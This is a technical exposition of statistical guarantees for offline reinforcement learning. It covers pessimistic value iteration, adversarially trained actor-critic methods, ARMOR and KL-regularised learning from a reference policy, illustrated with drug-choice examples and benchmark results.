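Without the penalty, more data may not help. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose rewards have normally distributed noise. The better option has a mean reward of 1 and the worse one has a mean of 0, but only one record in the dataset is of the worse option. A learner that picks the option with the higher average observed reward chooses the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however large the dataset, whereas the behaviour policy almost never chose it.

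If all three error bounds hold, the chosen drug cannot be much worse than any other drug a:

true rate of a ≤ lower bound of a + 2b(a) ≤ lower bound of the chosen drug + 2b(a) ≤ true rate of the chosen drug + 2b(a).

The loss relative to drug a is therefore at most twice a's penalty. This bound is 0.11 for the standard drug and 0.98 for the experimental drug. Averaging it over the doctors' prescriptions gives a bound of 0.14 on the loss relative to the behaviour policy.

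A larger penalty is not always safer. The learner picks the experimental drug if we multiply all three penalties by less than 0.53, and the standard drug if we multiply them by more than 1.74. The standard drug's success rate is 60%, which is below the 62.2% that the doctors' mixture achieved. A very large penalty makes the learner pick the most common action, which can be worse than the behaviour policy, whereas a very large α in CQL brings the learner back to the estimated behaviour policy.

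Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the best penalty can depend on the unknown quality of the data. With only one context, if the best action has more than half the records, the expected loss from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with the number of records. A penalty large enough to match that rate does badly when the best action is rarer, so no single setting of δ is optimal in both cases. With two or more contexts, the LCB rule achieves the best possible rate for any data quality, up to logarithmic factors. Always choosing the most common action can then fail even with unlimited data.

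### From one decision to many

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to problems with a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step:

1. For each state-action pair, estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty for that pair.
3. Clip the result so that it lies between zero and the largest return still possible.
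4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when moving one step back.

The guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error in the first step, for all pairs and steps simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. The data need not cover every action, and the data collector may change policy during collection.

VI-LCB, the version by Rashidinejad and colleagues for discounted problems, uses the penalty

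b(s, a) = V_max √( L / n(s, a) ), with L = 2,000 ln( 2(T + 1)|S||A| / δ ).

V_max is 1/(1 − γ), T is the number of rounds, and n(s, a) counts only the records used in the current round. The algorithm splits the data into T + 1 parts so that each round uses fresh records. It starts with the most common action in each state and changes the policy in a state only when that state's penalised value rises.

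In theory, the user only has to tune δ. But Hoeffding's inequality would allow a constant of ½ instead of 2,000, which would make the penalty 63 times smaller. Suppose the monthly clinic has two equally common states, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a million records, of which 10% concern the new drug. VI-LCB splits the records into 139 parts, and the penalties are about 25 for the standard drug and 75 for the new one, while the maximum possible value is 10. Every penalised estimate is negative, so the algorithm keeps its starting policy, which gives everyone the standard drug.

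### The central inequality

Let Q̂(s, a) be the penalised estimate after the iteration has converged, and let V̂(s) be its highest value in state s. The learned policy π̂ takes the action that attains this maximum. If the penalties cover the errors, then for every pair

r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)] − 2b(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)],

where r and E are the mean reward and the average over next states s′ in the real environment. The estimate can be too low by up to twice the penalty, but never too high.

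The right-hand inequality shows that V̂ does not overrate π̂. In each state, V̂(s) is at most the true reward for π̂'s action plus γ times the average V̂ of the next state. Applying the same inequality to the next state, and then to the one after it, replaces V̂ with true rewards step by step. Averaging over starting states gives

J(π̂) ≥ average V̂(s₀).

The left-hand inequality limits how far V̂ can underrate a comparator π. Because V̂(s) is a maximum, it is at least the average of Q̂(s, a) over π's actions. Following π from step to step therefore collects π's true rewards, minus twice the penalty each time:

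average V̂(s₀) ≥ J(π) − 2 × E_π[ b(s₀, a₀) + γb(s₁, a₁) + γ²b(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Together, these give the central inequality:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2 × (expected discounted sum of penalties along π's path).

Jin and colleagues prove the bound with the optimal policy as the comparator, while Rashidinejad and colleagues prove it for any comparator policy, with a small extra term because the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations.

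In the three-step template, ζ includes the sampling error of the learned policy. The bound here omits that error because the penalty already removes any overestimate. The data therefore need to cover only the comparator's path well. The learned policy may still go where data are scarce if its estimated value there outweighs the penalties.

The penalties also only have to cover the errors for one value function, V̂, whereas SPIBB's error bound covers every value function and so contains the factor 2^|S|. But V̂ depends on the same data as the errors. Using fresh records in each round removes this dependence, but each round then uses only a small part of the data.

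### The behaviour policy as comparator

Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted visits that π_β makes to each pair, and suppose the data follow these shares. If each round uses m records, a pair has about m·d(s, a) of them. The permitted loss relative to π_β is then roughly

ζ = (2V_max/(1 − γ)) √(L/m) × Σ √d(s, a) ≤ (2V_max/(1 − γ)) √( L|S||A|/m ).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A pair that π_β rarely visits has a large penalty but contributes little to the sum, so the bound requires no minimum count. The concentrability coefficient of π_β is 1, but the number of actions still appears in the bound because π_β may spread its probability over all of them.

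VI-LCB does not require the doctors' prescribing probabilities, yet this guarantee is relative to their true policy. The guarantee does not need the extra term that Simão and colleagues added to SPIBB's for the error in estimating that policy, although its ζ also grows with √(|S||A|).

In the monthly clinic, reducing ζ to 1 takes about 940 billion records with the published L. Replacing 2,000 with ½ lowers this to about 160 million. Splitting the data makes the second figure roughly 190 times larger than it would otherwise be.

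This ζ is never negative, so it cannot certify an improvement. But the average V̂(s₀) is a lower bound on J(π̂), and a user can compare this bound with an upper bound on J(π_β). If the three-drug example has 10,000 patients, with the same proportions and success rates, the LCB rule picks the experimental drug, with a lower bound of 0.745. The doctors' mixture has a true success rate of at most 0.644, so the certified gain is 0.10.

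### The optimal policy as comparator

Let C* be the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy that takes one action in each state. At least a fraction d*(s)/C* of the records are for the state-action pair that this policy uses in state s, where d*(s) is the fraction of the policy's visits that are to s. The same calculation gives an error proportional to √(|S|C*/m). This bound also holds relative to π_β, because no policy beats the optimal one, and it is tighter than the earlier bound relative to π_β if C* is smaller than the number of actions.

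For VI-LCB, the number of records needed to come within ε of the optimal return is of order |S|C*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), ignoring logarithms. Two changes reduce the power of 1/(1 − γ) from five to three. One is to reuse all the data in every round, which requires a more delicate proof that V̂ depends only weakly on the records of any one state. The other is to replace the Hoeffding penalty with one based on Bernstein's inequality:

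b(s, a) ≈ √( (variance of V̂ at the next state) / n(s, a) ) + 1/((1 − γ)n(s, a)).

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* calls the Hoeffding version "overly pessimistic" because it assumes the largest possible variance everywhere. The variance cannot be that large at every step, because the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Its total variance is therefore at most of order 1/(1 − γ)², and the variance at each step contributes only part of this total.

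With both changes, the required number of records is of order

|S|C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced this version of VI-LCB, and Chen and colleagues give a full proof. At γ = 0.99, lowering the exponent from five to three reduces the sample requirement by a factor of 10,000. The user does not need to know C*.

### Why no algorithm can do better

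Chen and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They construct a family of problems with two actions. In almost every state, one action is slightly better because it is more likely to keep the agent in a rewarding state, by a margin proportional to (1 − γ)²ε. Telling the two actions apart in one state takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records of that state. There are about |S| such states, and only about one in every C* records comes from them, so the total number of records needed is about |S|C*/((1 − γ)³ε²).

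If the dataset is smaller than a constant times this product, for every algorithm there is a problem in the family where the algorithm falls short of the optimum by more than ε with probability at least 1/4. This happens because datasets from different problems in the family are too similar for any algorithm to reliably tell the problems apart.

The result concerns the hardest problems, so an easier problem may need far less data. It also doesn't specify the constants. For |S| = 50, C* = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 500,000 records, but the error bound in Chen and colleagues' proof contains a factor of 140. The required number of records grows with the square of that factor, which raises it to nearly 10 billion, not counting another constant and a logarithmic factor.

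The lower bound also does not apply to matching the behaviour policy. In the constructed problems, π_β chooses between the two actions by coin toss, which can be reproduced without data. This policy is at least 12ε below the optimum, and the lower bound is on the data needed to reliably gain most of that difference.

### When the data miss the best action

C* is infinite if the optimal policy takes an action that never appears in the data. Steier writes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, which is true if improvement means approaching the optimum. If there were a fourth drug that the doctors never prescribed, it might cure everyone or no one, and the dataset would be the same either way.

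The learned policy can still improve on the behaviour policy, because the central inequality holds for any comparator. The certified gain of 0.10 with 10,000 patients does not depend on how good the fourth drug is. The learned policy competes with every policy that the data cover well. Jin and colleagues call this a "best effort" given the dataset.

The comparison with the optimal policy can also remain useful when coverage has small gaps. If a share ξ of the optimal policy's visits fall on uncovered state-action pairs and no penalty exceeds 1/(1 − γ), these pairs add at most 2ξ/(1 − γ)² to the bound on the loss. At γ = 0.9, where the maximum value is 10, a gap of 1% adds at most 2.

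### Large state spaces

Counts are of little use when states rarely repeat. Jin and colleagues therefore describe each state-action pair by a vector φ of d known features, and assume that mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Their penalty is

β √( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the records.

The penalty is small when the data contain many records with similar features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(n(s, a) + 1). The theorem sets β to c·dH√(ln(2dHK/δ)), where H is the number of steps, K is the number of trajectories and c is an unspecified constant, so it gives how β should grow but not its size. In a tabular problem with 50 states and four actions, d is 200, which makes this β far larger than a count-based penalty requires.

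With more general functions, such as neural networks, the learner chooses its value estimates from a class F. Realisability means that F contains the true value function of the policy under evaluation. Jiang and Xie point out that realisability is often not enough to learn the true value function, unlike in most of machine learning.

A two-visit example shows why. After the first visit, a patient recovers or relapses with equal probability, and the second visit brings a reward of 1 after recovery and 0 after relapse. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for the first visit, 1 for recovery and 0 for relapse. An incorrect value function assigns 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. We compare each function's value at each visit with the recorded reward plus the same function's value for the next state.

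| Function | Mean squared error, first visit | Mean squared error, second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The wrong function fits twice as well because the true function's errors include the unavoidable randomness of the next state. Subtracting the smallest error that any function in F achieves on the same targets corrects for this. The true function has a total error of only 0.0625 on the wrong function's targets, so the subtraction shows that the wrong function is wrong.

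This correction works if F also contains the best prediction of those targets. Bellman completeness requires this for the targets built from every function in F. It is much stronger than realisability, and enlarging F can break it, since each added function creates new targets that F must also fit. It holds automatically in Jin and colleagues' linear setting, apart from clipping.

Bellman-consistent pessimism uses this corrected error in place of a penalty for each pair. The learner keeps every function in F that fits the data well enough, rates each policy by the lowest starting value among the functions kept for it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. If the true value functions are among those kept, the rating never exceeds the policy's true return. Suppose that every function kept has a root-mean-square Bellman error of at most η over the data, where the Bellman error is the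 gap between the function and the best prediction of its targets. For any comparator π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − η√C(π) / (1 − γ).

For the behaviour policy, C = 1 and the permitted loss is η/(1 − γ). The number of states does not appear in this expression, but η depends on the size of F and on how close F is to being complete.

### Ignoring rare pairs

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. Its algorithm estimates how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and assigns a value of zero to any pair whose estimated share is below a threshold b. Zero is the lowest possible value when rewards are non-negative. The threshold b is the conservatism constant, and larger values are more cautious.

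SPIBB, by contrast, copies the behaviour policy on rare state-action pairs but still uses their estimated values. Liu and colleagues show that this can fail when the behaviour policy is unknown, because a few records give a poor estimate of both the policy and the value. Methods that filter actions only by their probability have a related weakness, since they still accept a common action in a very rare state.

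Their main theorem compares the learned policy with every policy that rarely leaves the well-sampled pairs, and the behaviour policy may not be one of them. If b is 5% in the three-drug example, the filter removes the experimental drug, even though the doctors prescribed it at 1% of visits.

A corollary for finite problems restores the comparison by requiring b to be no larger than μ_min, the share of the rarest pair. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes as the algorithm runs longer, its permitted loss is

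ζ = ( V_max / (b(1 − γ)³) ) ( |S||A|/n + √(|S||A|/n) ),

where n is the number of records. The condition on b means that, with accurate estimates of the shares, the filter removes nothing that the behaviour policy does. The guarantee therefore covers the least cautious use of the method, and it depends on the rarest pair, which the central inequality avoids. In the monthly clinic, μ_min is 0.05, and ζ = 1 requires about 160 billion records.

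Liu and colleagues tested the method on CartPole with 10,000 discretised states, two actions and 10,000 records. The corollary is vacuous here for any b, because |S||A|/n is 2. They tried thresholds equivalent to 50, 10 and 1 records and reported the best result for each dataset. Averaged over ten runs, the method beat both behaviour cloning and unfiltered Q-learning at every level of randomness in the behaviour policy. The best threshold was higher when the behaviour policy was less random, which fits the idea that narrow data require more caution.

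### Theoretical and tuned penalties

In the gridworld experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the best-performing count-based penalty was over 30,000 times smaller than the theoretical one. A penalty that small may not cover the errors, so the central inequality does not provide a guarantee.

Methods for large problems also estimate the penalty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two of them, MOPO and MOBILE, as forms of pessimistic value iteration. MOPO penalises the next-state variance predicted by a learned model, while MOBILE samples possible next states and measures how much the resulting targets vary. The paper reports that noise in such estimates causes problems in training. The noise also affects the guarantee, because a penalty that is too small at even one state-action pair can allow an overestimate.

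## A guarantee over a range of regularisation strengths: adversarially trained actor critic

In pessimistic value iteration, too large a penalty can make the learned policy worse than the behaviour policy, as in the three-drug example. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose ATAC, which avoids this problem. With unlimited data and under assumptions given below, the policy ATAC learns is at least as good as the behaviour policy at every regularisation strength. They call this property robust policy improvement.

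### Absolute and relative pessimism

Pessimistic value iteration maximises a lower bound on J(π), an approach Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. ATAC uses relative pessimism, which maximises a lower bound on J(π) − J(π_β). The two approaches can lead to different policies even in the single-visit clinic.

Suppose the doctors gave the standard drug to 80% of patients and the new drug to 20%, with success rates of 60% and 70% in the data. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives a range for each drug's true success rate. The last three columns show the share of patients who get the new drug under three criteria.

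| Patients | Standard drug's range | New drug's range | Best worst-case return | Best worst-case improvement | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–77% | 37–100% | 0% | 20% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 56–64% | 63–77% | 100% | 20% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 57–63% | 65–75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 patients, the standard drug's lower limit is higher than the new drug's, so absolute pessimism gives everyone the standard drug. If the recorded rates are correct, this lowers the success rate from 62% to 60%. Relative pessimism scores a policy by the worst case of (p − 0.2) × (new rate − standard rate), where p is the share of patients given the new drug. The second factor could be positive or negative, so any change from the doctors' mixture (p = 0.2) might do harm, and that mixture is the only policy whose worst case is zero.

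This protection can delay the switch to a better drug. With 2,000 patients, absolute pessimism already switches everyone, but relative pessimism does not yet, because the two ranges still overlap slightly.

The last column uses regret, the shortfall from the best policy. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising return and minimising regret are equivalent in a known environment but differ once the learner plans for the worst case.

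### The game between actor and critic

With many states and steps, nobody can list the possible returns of every policy. ATAC therefore finds a bad case for each policy by playing a game. An actor proposes a policy π, and a critic answers with a value function f from a chosen class F. Let f(s, π) be the average of f(s, a) over π's actions. The game uses two averages over the data:

L(π, f) = mean of ( f(s, π) − f(s, a) )

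E(π, f) = mean of ( f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ × average of f(s′, π) )²

L is the advantage of π's actions over the recorded ones, as estimated by f. E is the mean squared Bellman error, which is zero if f is the true value function of π. For each policy π, the critic f^π minimises L + βE, which gives a low estimate of π's advantage while limiting the Bellman error on the data. The actor maximises L(π, f^π) over policies, accounting for how f^π changes with π.

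The constant β controls how conservative ATAC is, and smaller values make it more cautious. Like VI-LCB, ATAC does not require π_β's action probabilities, but its guarantee is relative to the true π_β.

### Why every β is safe with unlimited data

The proof starts from an exact identity:

L(π, Q^π) = (1 − γ)( J(π) − J(π_β) ),

where Q^π is the true value function of π. This is the identity behind the repaired Soft-SPIBB algorithm with the two policies' roles exchanged. It averages over the states that π_β visits, which are the states in the data.

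Suppose that F contains Q^π. The critic could have chosen Q^π, whose Bellman error is zero, so

L(π, f^π) + βE(π, f^π) ≤ L(π, Q^π).

Because βE is never negative, dropping it from the left-hand side gives

L(π, f^π) ≤ (1 − γ)( J(π) − J(π_β) ).

The actor's objective is therefore a lower bound on the true improvement, up to the factor 1 − γ. At π = π_β it is exactly zero, because f(s, π_β) and the recorded f(s, a) have the same average whatever f is. The actor picks the policy π̂ with the highest objective, so

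(1 − γ)( J(π̂) − J(π_β) ) ≥ L(π̂, f^π̂) ≥ L(π_β, f^π_β) = 0.

The only property of β in this argument is that it is not negative. The argument also requires no coverage of any policy other than π_β, but it does need three other assumptions:

- F contains the true value function of the learned policy. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so Cheng and colleagues assume this for every policy the actor may choose.
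- The actor's policy class contains π_β.
- The actor and critic solve their optimisation problems exactly.

The first assumption matters because if F contained only functions that ignore the action, L would be zero for every policy, and the actor could return the worst policy. This result does not require Bellman completeness.

### How β relates to CQL's α

β runs in the opposite direction to CQL's α. In a single-visit problem with no restriction on F, setting the derivative of the critic's objective to zero gives

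f(a) = r(a) − (w(a) − 1)/(2β),

which is CQL's adjustment with α = 1/(2β). The actor then maximises J(π) − J(π_β) − χ²/(2β). In the 80/20 clinic with unlimited data, the new drug's share is 21.6% at β = 1, 36% at β = 10 and 100% from β = 50 upwards.

At β = 0 the critic can ignore the rewards. Whenever the actor departs from π_β, the critic can give low values to the actions the actor takes more often than π_β does and high values to the others. If F is rich enough, the actor's best response is to copy π_β exactly, so ATAC becomes imitation learning. Absolute pessimism isn't similarly safe at β = 0, because its critic can value every action at zero, and then all policies score the same.

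CQL as people usually run it also lacks this endpoint. Cheng and colleagues show that, without the term that fits the data, its critic assigns the same value to every action in a recorded state, so the resulting policy is arbitrary. This happens because CQL looks for a critic first and then derives the policy from it, whereas ATAC looks for a policy that does well against the worst critic for that policy.

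### What remains with finite data

A finite dataset introduces two sampling errors. First, L(π_β, f) is no longer exactly zero, because the recorded actions only approximately follow π_β's probabilities. Second, the critic estimates the Bellman error, using the correction described in the previous section. The true value function has a small positive estimated error, because some other function in F may fit the noise better. The critic multiplies this error by β.

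Let N be the number of independent records and let d = ln(|F||Π|/δ), where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies in the two classes. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, the loss relative to π_β is at most

ζ = ( V_max/(1 − γ) ) √(d/N) + βV_max² d / ((1 − γ)N) + optimisation error.

"Any β" therefore means "any β that is small compared with N". The theorem also permits some loss at every β, including zero. The following table sets the unspecified constant to 1 and leaves out the optimisation error. It assumes γ = 0.9, a maximum return of 10, a million functions, a million policies, and δ = 0.05.

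| β | ζ with 1 million records | ζ with 100 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 31 (vacuous) | 0.36 |

A small β protects the comparison with π_β but limits what the actor can learn. To compete with any other policy that the data cover, the theorem prescribes

β proportional to (N/d)^(2/3) / V_max.

(The theorem's informal statement has a different power of V_max, but the version in the appendix is the one that balances the errors.) This choice is a compromise. L can vary only by about V_max, so the critic will accept a squared Bellman error of about V_max/β to make a policy look worse. Its square root, √(V_max/β), limits how well ATAC can judge other policies, and it shrinks as β grows. The sampling term βV_max²d/N grows with β. Setting the two equal gives the prescribed β and a loss relative to the other policy of order

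( V_max √C / (1 − γ) ) (d/N)^(1/3),

where C measures how well the data cover that policy. This bound also requires approximate completeness.

In the table's example, the prescribed β is about 100 with a million records and 2,200 with 100 million. At these values ζ is 3.7 and 0.73, so the β that allows the most learning also weakens the guarantee relative to π_β. The bound on the loss then shrinks as 1/N^(1/3) instead of 1/√N, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times the data instead of 100 times.

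The optimisation error comes from how ATAC plays the game, alternating between critic and actor for K rounds. It outputs a random mixture of the K policies, drawing one at the start of each trajectory. The actor's update must have vanishing average regret, which Cheng and colleagues can guarantee efficiently only for linear value functions and a particular form of policy. That update also makes the policies more complex in every round, and allowing for this slows the rate to 1/N^(1/5).

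### Benchmark scores and the sweep over β

For the D4RL tasks, Cheng and colleagues use neural networks and train the actor with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller than the critic's, so that the critic can adjust as the actor changes. They tried β values from 0 to 256 and chose the best for each dataset by testing in the environment. For the best saved policies, the chosen β was 64 on six of the eight walker and hopper datasets, and it tended to be smaller on datasets containing expert trajectories.

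With the chosen β, the median final policy of ten runs beat the behaviour policy on all 12 walking datasets but on only two of the 12 robotic-hand datasets. It came within about two points on two others. On the eight datasets from human demonstrations or from policies cloned from them, ATAC did not reach the behaviour policy's score at any β. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor's policy class cannot represent human behaviour, which may depend on more than the current state.

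The last column of the next table shows how many policies scored below the behaviour policy, across all values of β, all ten runs and all stages of training after the first 100 epochs. "Absolute version" is the same implementation with absolute pessimism, and "medium-replay" data come from the training history of a partly trained policy.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL | ATAC policies below behaviour policy |
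|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.5 | Under 10% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 40–50% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 | 60–70% |
| Halfcheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | Under 10% |
| Robotic hand, hammer, expert | 96.3 | 126.9 | 99.2 | 86.7 | 60–70% |
| Robotic hand, pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | All |

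On the walker's medium-replay data, at least 30% of the policies lost nearly all of the behaviour policy's return. Outside the human and cloned data, the median policy did worse than the behaviour policy on five of 16 datasets. Cheng and colleagues write that on such datasets more than 60% of policies kept at least 80% of the behaviour policy's return, but their own percentiles contradict this for three of the five.

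The pool includes very large values of β and policies that had not finished training, so it is a harsher test than the theorem requires. Results are much better in sweeps that use the best saved policy from each run. On the hopper datasets, ATAC beat the behaviour policy at almost every β except very large ones. On one of these datasets, ATAC beat it from β = 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version succeeded only in a narrow range. However, finding the best saved policy requires trials in the environment.

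Cheng and colleagues suggest making such trials part of the method, starting at β = 0 and raising β until performance drops. This is sensible for a deployed system that can tolerate a small loss, but the user finds the limit only by deploying a policy that exceeds it.

Jiang and Xie explain why the theory may not carry over to neural networks. Practical versions update each value towards targets computed from a partly frozen copy of the critic, so pessimism about early decisions has little influence on the values of later ones, which breaks the guarantee. Their objection concerns the absolute version, which applies pessimism only at the starting state. ATAC applies it at every recorded state, but half of its Bellman loss uses the same kind of frozen targets.

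### A faster rate with averaged errors

Cheng and colleagues note that a hard limit on the Bellman error, in place of the β-weighted penalty, would restore the 1/√N rate but would be difficult to implement. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the penalty and change the error it measures. Their method, A-Crab, replaces E with

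the largest value, over w in a class W, of | mean of w(s, a)( f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π) ) |.

Here w is the ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data. Without the square, random errors in individual records cancel in the average, so the estimate needs no correction and the proof needs no completeness assumption.

A fixed β = 2 then gives a loss of order 1/√N relative to any policy whose visit ratio is in W. W always contains the behaviour policy's ratio, which is 1 everywhere, so this setting achieves the fast rate against both the behaviour policy and the other policies covered by W. ATAC's prescribed β does not achieve both. For other values of β, the bound on the loss relative to the behaviour policy is proportional to (β + 1)/√N, so it is small only when β is small compared with √N.

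Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem in which ATAC, at its prescribed β, falls short of the best policy by order 1/N^(1/3) with at least a constant probability. A tighter proof therefore could not improve the slow rate at this β.

Their experiments use a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. It adds a simplified form of the new penalty to ATAC's squared error, keeps ATAC's β, and introduces another constant, for which they tried eight values. On three walking datasets, its returns were higher than ATAC's and varied less between runs.

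### Improving on any reference policy

A user may want to improve on a reference policy other than the one that collected the data. For example, a clinic might want to improve on one hospital's treatment protocol using records from another. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to this case with a method called ARMOR. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference policy across those models.

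As the first section explained, such a policy is no worse than the reference if the true model is among the models considered, so ζ = 0 even for finite data. The true model is among them with probability at least 1 − δ once the tolerance for a worse fit reaches c·ln(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of candidate models and c is an unspecified constant. The fit is a sum over all records, so this threshold does not grow with the dataset. Any larger tolerance also preserves the guarantee but makes the method more cautious.

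ATAC has no such exact result because it compares the policy with a finite sample of recorded actions, whereas ARMOR can run the reference policy inside each model. ARMOR's result requires that the user can query the reference policy in any state and that the candidate models include the true one.

The data need not cover the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row and an agent that starts in the middle. The data contain only moves to the left, which lead to a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy always moves right and reaches a reward of 1 that is not in the data. Some models consistent with the data include that reward, so the only way for the agent to be sure of doing at least as well as the reference policy is to move right too.

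A guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy does not imply any improvement on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR cannot improve on a policy that is optimal in at least one of the models it keeps. In the clinic with 100 patients, the data are consistent with either drug being better. ARMOR would therefore return the reference policy whether it was "everyone gets the standard drug" or "everyone gets the new drug". Running ARMOR again on its own output does not help either.

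Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a neural-network version on 14 D4RL datasets, with a reference policy that imitated an expert and took actions missing from the data. Over a range of regularisation strengths, the learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. The test was lenient, because overlapping confidence intervals counted as no worse. The other hyperparameters still need careful tuning, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training does not find a model close to the worst case.

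## KL-regularised learning from a reference policy

ATAC and ARMOR guard against performing worse than a reference policy by optimising against a worst-case critic or model of the environment. Developers who fine-tune language models usually take a simpler approach, rewarding the language model for responses that people prefer and penalising it for moving away from the model they started with.

The problem has one step, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. The objective is

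J_η(π) = J(π) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL is the divergence from the PAC-Bayes bounds, applied here to the two policies' response probabilities and averaged over prompts. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. It is also the behaviour policy if it wrote the responses in the dataset, as most of the theorems below assume. The conservatism constant is η, and smaller values are more cautious.

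### The optimum and the relative guarantee

The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) e^(ηr(x,a)) / Z(x),

where r is the true reward and Z(x) is the mean of e^(ηr) over π_ref's responses to x. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives an exact identity, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses:

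J_η(π*) − J_η(π) = KL(π‖π*)/η.

Now let err(n, η) be an upper bound on this gap for the learned policy π̂, valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The reference policy is one of the candidates and its penalty is zero, so J_η(π*) is at least J(π_ref). Therefore J_η(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) − err(n, η), or

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) + KL(π̂‖π_ref)/η − err(n, η).

The permitted loss is ζ = err(n, η) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)/η. A user can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from π̂ and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under π̂ and π_ref. The error term err(n, η) is harder to evaluate because most published bounds leave out constants.

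Suppose the starting model gives a good answer (reward 1) 10% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) otherwise. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of η.

| η | Good answer's share | KL divergence | Guaranteed gain if err = 0 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

The guarantee understates the gain because the derivation treats J_η(π*) as if it were no higher than J(π_ref).

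### Why the error can shrink as 1/n

Suppose the learner replaces r with an estimate r̂ in the formula for π*. At η = 2, overestimating the good answer's advantage by 0.1 raises its share from 45% to 50% but lowers J_η by 0.0025. Halving the overestimate to 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.0006, about a quarter as much. The objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers J_η by roughly the square of that error.

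Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, state this as an inequality:

J_η(π*) − J_η(π̂) ≤ η × mean of (r̂ − r)² over the responses of an intermediate policy.

The intermediate policy is the regularised optimum for some weighted average of r and r̂. Reward estimates are typically off by about 1/√n, so the gap is of order η/n. Without regularisation, a small estimation error can make the learner switch entirely to the worse of two answers. The loss is then proportional to the error itself, which gives the usual 1/√n rate.

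The fast rate applies to J_η, not to the true return. If the learner underestimates the good answer's advantage by 0.1, J_η falls by 0.0024 but the true return falls by 0.049, because the KL penalty also falls. The relative guarantee accounts for this because it uses the learned policy's actual divergence.

### What the data must cover

Nobody knows the intermediate policy in advance. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave the first analysis with this fast rate for contextual bandits, but they required the data to cover every response. With finitely many prompts and responses, their coverage coefficient is one divided by the rarest prompt-response pair's share of the data, so it is a million if that pair appears once in a million records.

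The 2025 paper removes this requirement by using pessimistic estimates, which with high probability never exceed r. Compared with π*, the learned policy π̂ then shifts probability away from the responses whose rewards are most underestimated, where the errors are largest. Moving from π* towards π̂ can therefore only reduce the mean squared error, so the data need to cover only π*.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the estimates without any penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every regularised optimum has importance weights between e^(−η) and e^η. Data from π_ref therefore cover all the candidates to some extent, but the price is exponential in η. To bring the gap in J_η below ε, it is enough to have

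6η e^(2η+1) C ln(N/δ)/ε

comparisons between pairs of responses. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, and C is 1 if the data match π_ref. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 1.8 billion at η = 5.

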